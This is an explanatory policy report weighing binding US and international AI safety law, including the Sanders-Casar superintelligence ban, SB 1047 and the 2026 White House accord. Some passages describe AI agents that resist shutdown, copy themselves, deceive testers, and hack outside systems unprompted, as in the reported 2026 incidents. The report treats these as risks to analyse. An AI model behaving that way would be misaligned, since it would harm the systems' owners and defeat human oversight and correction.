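# Should AI safety concerns shape US federal policy and international law, and who is qualified to say?

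## The question, the terms and the law as it stands

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Since 2023, many researchers and the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems have warned that advanced AI could kill people on a very large scale or permanently escape human control. Some who share this worry want governments to pass binding laws before anyone can prove the danger is real. Critics answer that the danger is too uncertain to justify coercion, or that the people who warn of it lack the knowledge or independence to guide policy. The debate is about to reach a new US Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and many of them have promised AI legislation that President Donald Trump seems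 likely to resist.

### Three questions that run together

The report's question has three parts. The first is whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which is a matter of fact and forecasting. The second is whether that possibility justifies a law with penalties, which also depends on the burdens the law would impose, how well officials could enforce it, and how much proof a government should require before it coerces anyone. The third is whose judgment should count, which depends on expertise, self-interest and, in a democracy, who gets to decide.

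People can answer these questions in almost any combination. A senator might think the danger is real but vote against a licensing scheme because she expects the agency in charge to run it badly. Another might find extinction far-fetched but still want companies to report accidents. An executive's warning about his own product may be true even if he stands to gain from the rules he asks for.

Politicians tend to treat who believes AI is dangerous, whether it is, and what to do about it as a single question. Senator Bernie Sanders did so in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), which quoted him calling it "insane" to keep building a technology that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say we cannot control". Senator Elizabeth Warren, after a hearing on a scandal over chips and China, argued that the conduct of Jensen Huang, chief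 executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, showed both that nobody should trust him and that Congress must legislate. His conduct may well be a reason to discount his assurances, but it is not evidence of how AI systems will behave. Trump makes a similar mistake in arguing for AI's growth. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he vows to "never stifle the growth" of AI and adds that "we're leading by a lot". A lead over China might be a reason not to slow down, but it has no bearing on whether the technology is safe.

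### The basic terms

Federal law defines AI very broadly. In *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, which Congress enacted as part of a research initiative, AI means roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including a film recommender. The safety debate concerns a much smaller group called *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. To define such a group clearly, lawmakers often set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI set its main threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while a bill now before the House uses 10²⁵. Such a threshold is fairly easy to check, but it becomes outdated as better training methods get more capability out of the same computation.

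A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, and a legislator can support rules against catastrophic risks without believing in existential ones. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. A *speculative risk* is a harm that people infer from argument or indirect evidence, without any observed cases. The term describes the state of the evidence, so a speculative risk may still turn out to be real.

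Researchers use *superintelligence* for AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and no such system is known to exist. Legal definitions vary. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the ban that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed would also cover AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. On 29 September 2026 he directed federal agencies to do the same, so an official American document on "super intelligence" may concern an ordinary chatbot. Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* pointed out that this usage stretches the term to cover today's systems.

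The argument that an AI program could escape human control starts with how such programs are made. Engineers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The measure only approximates what they want, so the model can learn to score well in ways they did not intend. Companies now run such models as *agents*, programs that take actions on their own, such as writing and running code. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has more access and avoids correction, so a capable enough agent might resist shutdown or copy itself to other machines without being told to. If it were also better than its overseers at breaking into computers and deceiving people, they might not be able to regain control. Critics dispute each step of this argument, and some steps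 have much better evidence than others.

### What governments can use

A *binding rule* is a legal duty backed by penalties or orders. In the American federal system, the main source of such duties is the *statute*, a law passed by Congress. A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives and, for most subjects, the support of sixty of the hundred senators, because a smaller majority cannot end a filibuster, the use of prolonged debate to block a vote. It then needs the president's signature or, if the president vetoes it, a two-thirds vote in each chamber. An *agency rule* supplies the detail. Congress gives an agency power over a subject, and the agency writes requirements. Courts will enforce those requirements as long as they stay within that power.

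An *executive order* is a president's instruction to the executive branch about how to use powers that the Constitution or a statute already supplies. The next president can revoke it with a signature. A *voluntary accord* is even weaker, because it is a public promise by companies that they may drop.

States can pass their own laws, and California and New York have done so for frontier models. *Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can bar all state laws on a subject, or it can set a floor that overrides only weaker ones. The Trump administration has tried to achieve some of this without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order issued that December, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A legislative framework followed in March 2026,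 and in July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws already conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. State legislators seem to agree, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found them increasingly passing AI laws six months after the order.

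Internationally, a *treaty* binds the states that join it. The United States joins a treaty, in the constitutional sense, only when the president ratifies it with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. *Customary international law* comes from what states generally do in the belief that law requires it, and it binds states without a signature. A *non-binding declaration*, the usual product of AI summits, carries political weight but creates no legal duty. The present administration has shown little interest in anything stronger. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the American delegation's speech.

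### From one sentence to an accord

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gave no probability of extinction, did not explain how AI might cause it and proposed no law, which made it easy for people who disagreed on those points to sign. The signatures are therefore evidence that the signatories thought the risk deserved attention, but not that they agreed on what governments should do.

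The White House responded that summer with *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), an accord in which leading AI companies promised, among other things, internal and external *red-teaming*, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect. The nearest thing to such regulation was Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of models above the 10²⁶ line to report safety-test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

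Trump set out his own approach to frontier models on 2 June 2026, in the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). He begins by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledges that advanced AI also brings "new national security considerations" that call for coordinated government action. These are mostly about hacking. The order sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

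Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore may not treat this part of the order as permission to build a licensing system, but Congress could still create one by statute. People often read the clause too broadly. The Standard, for example, took it to rule out mandatory licensing.

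The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, meaning making systems follow human values, toward protecting systems from attack. It also warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Outsiders had trouble judging even the voluntary framework. It was due by 1 August, but on 9 September a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

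The most recent step is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which followed a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems. Trump signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. AP later listed Altman as a signatory, but the reports from the time that name all six list Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

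Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their makers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
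- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The accord goes further into company governance than the 2023 promises did, and outside audits could matter a good deal if the auditors get real access. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. No statute backs it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Federal Trade Commission might conceivably pursue a company that lied to customers about keeping its word, though the offense would be the lie rather than the unsafe model. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies that made the 2023 promises had also expected regulation to follow.

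### The position in early December 2026

No federal statute yet imposes general safety duties on developers of frontier models. In July the Congressional Research Service still listed mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider. The September accord did not change the law, and on the day it was signed Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By 4 December, AP reported that several bills and drafts were circulating, with no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. The outgoing Congress may yet pass limits on chip exports to China, but those would govern who can buy the hardware, not the safety of American models.

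Developers are already subject to state laws and to ordinary federal criminal law, such as the law against computer fraud, and Trump pointed to the Justice Department and the FBI as regulation that already exists. The executive branch has also used compulsion at least once. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But developers have no standing federal duty to test a model, report on it or meet a safety standard before anything has gone wrong.

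The election made such a law more likely, but passing one will still not be easy. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They gained nine Senate seats, the most in a midterm since 1958 (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026), but their 56 are still four short of the sixty votes that most bills need. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a united Democratic Party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

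Proposals range from incident reporting and independent audits to a required "kill switch" and an outright ban on superintelligence. Congress has not settled whether a federal law should preempt state law, or whether the Senate needs a new committee for the subject. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to push legislators toward light rules. Cato favors that outcome, but the number of votes needed to override a veto gives the prediction some support. Republicans have already sponsored or cosponsored some of the pending bills. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell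 & Moring, identifies openings in that bipartisan interest but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

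## The case for binding law now

The people who want Congress to act before anyone has proved that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about what Congress should do, but most of them rely on the same argument:

1. Advanced AI could do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Conclusive evidence of the danger may come only with the harm itself.
3. Competition keeps developers from restraining themselves reliably.
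4. Laws take years to make.
5. Governments must therefore act before they have proof.

The first four lines are empirical claims, but the fifth also depends on a value judgment that failing to prevent a permanent disaster is a much worse mistake than burdening an industry for nothing. A person could accept all four claims and still think that AI's benefits are worth the gamble, or that the state should never threaten people with prison over a conjecture. Sanders made the value judgment openly in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, where he said he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be asleep at the wheel.

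The case for binding law depends on one more empirical claim, that the law would reduce the danger. Even if all four premises are true, a ban could make things worse, for example by moving the work to a country with less careful developers.

### How well the premises hold up

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a well-known version of the irreversibility claim in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that even a machine built to fetch coffee has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, take the idea furthest. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but that nobody would survive a failure with superintelligence to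 try again. Some people who have worked at AI companies are nearly as pessimistic. Jacob Coxon, who quit his research job at Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future if nobody reins it in. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

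Sanders's own examples are weaker. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he worried about an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Those are terrible, but humanity recovered from Chernobyl and every pandemic so far, and governments tightened their rules afterward. If that were the worst AI could do, governments could still legislate after the first accident, although people would already have been harmed. The irreversibility premise therefore applies only to extinction and permanent loss of control, for which there is the least direct evidence.

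The claim that conclusive evidence of danger will come too late is plausible. Tests of today's model may be a poor guide to a more capable successor, and a model good enough at deceiving its testers would look safe. But weaker evidence can come earlier. The ban's sponsors themselves cite this summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which came well before any catastrophe. The claim therefore holds only for conclusive evidence. A legislator who waits for that may wait too long, but she doesn't have to act without any evidence.

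Of the argument's premises, the one about competition gets the most support from the industry itself. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Sanders's office recalled that major developers had promised to halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely or outpaced their safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, his office said that none of them had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". The argument doesn't need so broad a charge. The premise could hold even if a few companies paused voluntarily, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and can start again whenever it likes.

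Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes close to conceding the case for binding law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, which the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match. A company can let evaluators in without falling behind, but slowing down only makes commercial sense if its rivals slow down too. An agreement among rivals to work more slowly might also violate antitrust law, so even a willing company has a practical reason to want the government involved.

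Employees of AI companies had used nearly the same phrase in July, when they titled a letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since made a similar argument, writing in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that a good outcome "likely involves the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from its default path. These statements don't prove that binding law would work better than a private agreement, but they suggest that the people running these companies don't believe in individual restraint as a plan.

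More than three years after the 2023 promises, Congress has not replaced them with a statute. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original House backers of the Sanders-Casar bill, says action "can't wait until 2027".

Congress can move quickly after a disaster, but that helps only if the country survives it. Congress passed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security about fourteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the department opened a few months later. If Hinton's estimate is right, a law that depends on building a new department might already be too slow, which is one reason some advocates want a pause to start first.

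### From audits to a permanent ban

People can accept the argument for binding law and still disagree about almost everything it should require. OpenAI, a leading developer, called for mandatory national rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, but mandatory rules can still be fairly light. A discussion draft in Congress is one example of a milder approach. Its title on frontier models is built on terms such as "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", an outside body that checks developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office.

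An older Senate bill would put the government in charge of testing AI systems. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a program that tests the most powerful ones for dangerous behavior. Developers who refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the one Sanders and Casar chose.

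Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell backed a more conditional approach in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an article they co-wrote in the journal Science. It would make developers show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Governments would prepare strong powers in advance, including licensing or halting the development of exceptionally capable systems. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. This is a clever answer to the slowness of law, because Congress could do the slow work of legislating now, while most of the burden would fall on developers only if the feared capabilities appeared. But it depends on someone recognizing those capabilities in time.

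All three scientists also signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Russell described this as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The prohibition in the Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, is permanent.

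The bill lost a potential ally because its ban would be permanent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting the industry's claims about its models, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) still wants the agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

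MIRI would object that an American law could only be a start. It thinks superintelligence built anywhere with present methods would kill everyone, so it wants an internationally enforced halt to its development.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. It combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, though people who argue about it often treat the two as a single measure. Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. Both versions went to committee. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in Britain have a similar aim.

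The House bill's pause would apply to "advanced" AI systems, generally those whose developers used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train them. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. Once the pause began, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually for a particular task), or deploy one that was still unreleased. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but only unchanged. Read strictly, the bill would stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, so it would need an exception for safety repairs.

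The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. The sponsors' summaries give no date, so the length of the pause would depend on how fast a president nominates people, the Senate confirms them and Congress pays for them. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Trump would have an incentive to shorten it. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". If Congress somehow enacted the bill before his term ends in January 2029, he would choose the secretary who writes the rules and enforces the ban. The sponsors' main safeguard is an advisory board of scientists, whose advice would not bind the secretary.

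After the pause, developers would submit plans before they started work and get final approval before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. These rules amount to a licensing system, which Trump declined to create in his June order.

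The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, their release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, had narrowed this to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The change was an improvement, since a chatbot that writes, translates and passes exams as well as an ordinary person arguably already met the earlier definition. Both versions separately cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

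The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's Chinese-language report, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds evading shutdown, unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more capable AI). It also says the ban would cover owning or funding such systems.

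Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees without decision-making power could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its assets and intellectual property, and the government could force it to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Because these penalties are severe, it matters a great deal whether people can tell what the law prohibits.

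### Does the threshold catch too much?

The computation threshold is low. A developer could reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, running at 40 percent of their top speed. The research group Epoch AI had already identified more than thirty models above the threshold in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released for anyone to download in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A university researcher who fine-tuned that model to summarize medical records would apparently be breaking the pause.

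The sponsors have a reasonable reply to part of this criticism. They want to stop today's leading developers, and a threshold above every existing model would let those developers continue until they crossed it. Casar has also stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and most commercial software falls far below 10²⁵ operations. The secretary could also raise the threshold later.

None of that helps the researcher with the old model, particularly before there is a secretary. People have used models of that generation for years, and nobody seriously expects one to take over the world after some extra training on medical records. The sponsors could fix this and keep the pause by exempting models released before a certain date or by applying the freeze only to large amounts of additional training. The objection is right about the current bill, but it doesn't show that a pause has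 to be this broad.

### Can anyone apply the definition?

Defining the banned system is harder. "Exceeds human cognitive performance" could mean exceeding the average adult or the best specialist, and "most domains" depends on how someone divides human thought into domains. A model may prove difficult theorems and still fail at a task that a competent office assistant could do. The alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can run that test as an experiment, so officials would have to infer the answer from narrower tests of hacking, deception and planning.

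Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues from a libertarian position that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is mostly right. In their release, the sponsors warn that models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI, and the bill's list of forbidden precursors includes similar capabilities for all three. Deception is an even clearer case, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked. Unless the department set some minimum level, the ban would cover most of the market.

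Supporters of the bill can answer that this is deliberate. If AI systems can already break into other people's computers, the government should deal with them now, and the bill lets the department supervise the removal of a dangerous capability without destroying the whole model. Supporters can also point out that other federal criminal laws are broadly worded. The Sherman Act punishes contracts "in restraint of trade" with up to ten years in prison, and courts have worked out over more than a century which contracts count.

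The precedent is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI developers would need to know the answer before the next training run, and they often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The requirement of recklessness would give them some protection, since prosecutors usually have to show that a reckless person knew of a serious risk and ignored it. But it could also discourage engineers from testing thoroughly, because only those who find a warning sign can be accused of ignoring it. The department's own monitoring would reduce this problem only if it happened early and often.

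A narrower bill could drop the general comparison with human intelligence and ban specific, testable capabilities above stated levels. It would be easier to enforce but would miss dangers nobody had thought to list, which is presumably why the sponsors also wanted the general definition.

### If no chance of catastrophe is acceptable

The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk on 5 October 2026, though it has little power over how developers train frontier models. Representatives of the developers testified, as did people who had recently left those companies. In an unusually blunt statement for the industry, OpenAI's witness said that a 1, 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe was unacceptable.

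Taken literally, this is a much stronger position than a call for national rules. If catastrophe means extinction, a 1 percent chance corresponds to about 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. A developer that took a 0.1 percent chance every year would reach about 1 percent in ten years, and several developers doing the same would get there sooner. OpenAI would therefore have to show that the combined risk from its work stayed well below 1 percent, and there is no accepted method for doing that. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity is far above the limit. Anyone who accepted both his estimate and the witness's limit would have to stop building more capable systems until the estimate fell, which is closer to the pause that Sanders and Casar want than to an audit requirement.

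OpenAI could avoid this by arguing that if it stopped, other companies or countries would build the same systems less carefully. On that view, its work should be judged by how much it increases or reduces the danger. The argument may be sound, but it changes what "acceptable" means. If every available choice leaves the risk above 1 percent, a rule against any such risk forbids them all and gives no basis for choosing among them. The company would then have to defend taking a risk of 1 percent or more as the least bad option, which is hard to reconcile with calling that risk unacceptable.

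Casar would presumably add that this isn't the company's decision. Under voluntary commitments, firms act on their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". A binding law would have to set that tolerance itself, explicitly or implicitly. The discussion draft from Trahan's office defines the term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so its drafters expect some risk to remain.

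## The case against binding law on uncertain grounds

A legislature that passes a law to limit catastrophic risk from AI has to defend it to people who doubt that the risk exists or that the law would reduce it. They raise four objections. Some say a state may not coerce people because of a contested prediction. Some think existing law is enough until somebody shows what danger AI adds. Others expect safety rules to backfire, and others argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Politicians often combine these objections, but an answer to one may not answer the others.

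### SB 1047 and the Lofgren letter

All four objections came up in 2024 over California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the text, defines the "critical harm" that developers had to guard against. The definition doesn't require superintelligence. It covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covers harm on that scale from a model acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

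Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against intruders, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The developer also had to undergo a yearly outside compliance audit and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, but did not need a license. If a violation did harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the penalty for a first violation would be at most about $10 million, much milder than the prison terms in the Sanders-Casar bill.

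R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the "limited duty exemption" in an earlier draft would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. A California Assembly committee proposed removing the clause, and the final text requires reasonable care instead.

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, asked Wiener to put the bill aside. Her three-page letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, made some version of all four objections. She called the science of AI safety immature and said that the standards developers would have to follow did not exist yet. She saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also expected the bill to stop developers from releasing *open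 models*, whose files anyone can download, and feared that companies would keep their products out of California.

### Who has to justify what

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most careful version of the objection from legitimacy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that acts on a forecast owes people an explanation, unlike someone who predicts the winner of the Kentucky Derby. A core principle of liberal democracy, they say, is that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They consider predictions of AI catastrophe controversial in this sense because no forecaster can show a skeptic where the numbers come from. The need to explain is greater when a policy imposes large and uneven burdens. A ban on releasing open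 models, for instance, would force the companies and people who benefit from them to give up those benefits because of a speculative danger.

On this view, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this even to their own treatment of the evidence. Because people use high risk estimates to argue for restrictions, they discuss at length why forecasters might exaggerate the risk and leave out why forecasters might understate it. They still want governments to act, and favor policies that are useful across a range of estimates, including one where the risk is negligible.

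The two widened the argument in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which answers an advocate of restrictions on what companies may release. The blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes three of its complaints about extraordinary interventions: they restrict activity because of anticipated harms, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal governance. The first two apply at least partly to SB 1047, since a developer could have been liable for something a user did. The third doesn't, because a bill that goes through committees and a floor vote is normal governance. That complaint would be fairer against the executive branch's order that Anthropic suspend access to a model.

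A reader commented below the original essay that if nobody can estimate the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A policy should also help if the danger turns out to be high.

Opponents of binding law could answer that coercion needs a justification and private activity doesn't. That is convincing when people endanger only themselves, but a developer's mistake could kill strangers who never agreed to the risk, and the belief that those strangers are safe is as controversial as the belief that they aren't. Governments already put the burden of proof on the maker in some industries. In the United States, a drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it.

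The comparison with drugs is limited, though, because a drug company can run a clinical trial, while an AI developer has no accepted test that would show its model could never contribute to a catastrophe. Putting the full burden of proof on developers could therefore amount to a ban. The legitimacy objection is serious against a permanent prohibition with prison terms, but weak against a duty to test and report, which does little harm if the fear is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that lower-stakes policies need less justification. Most of SB 1047 consisted of such lower-stakes requirements. Its ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm was more open to the objection, because officials would have had to judge that risk without settled methods, as Lofgren complained.

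### The danger AI adds

*Marginal risk* is the danger an AI system adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If a chatbot explains how to grow a bacterium and a library book does too, restricting the chatbot achieves little. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, would make marginal risk the test for new law. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he says government should depart from existing rules only once it understands how AI's risks differ from those of existing computer systems.

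His evidence is a series of warnings about harms that mostly did not happen. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but companies have since run far more powerful models for years, and he says this has had minimal effect on the threats people face. Others expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen a meaningful example. In the meantime, a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* proposes that officials enforce existing law against harmful uses and make targeted changes only where it falls short. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argues in a16z's *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* that current laws may already deal with many of the risks people attribute to AI.

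Casado is right to ask what AI adds, but he sets an unusually high bar. He defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that demands a "paradigmatic shift in policy", and gives early internet worms as an example. AI could make an old crime much cheaper or more common without creating a new class of risk, and a legislature might still reasonably respond.

A binding law can also include a test of marginal risk. SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Wiener and Casado differ over who must assess marginal risk. Wiener would have made the developer assess the model before release. Casado wants regulators to wait for research on marginal risk, which could take a very long time because he does not propose requiring anyone to do that research or to give outsiders the access it would need.

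Existing law also has a gap. Federal computer-crime law mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into a system. In this summer's incidents, AI agents hacked outside organizations without anyone telling them to, so prosecutors may not find anyone who acted knowingly or intentionally. Victims might still sue for negligence, and courts would work out the standard of care case by case. SB 1047 tried to fill some of the gap by covering unsupervised AI conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. In December 2024, Casado could fairly call most of this hypothetical, but it is now harder to say that about hacking.

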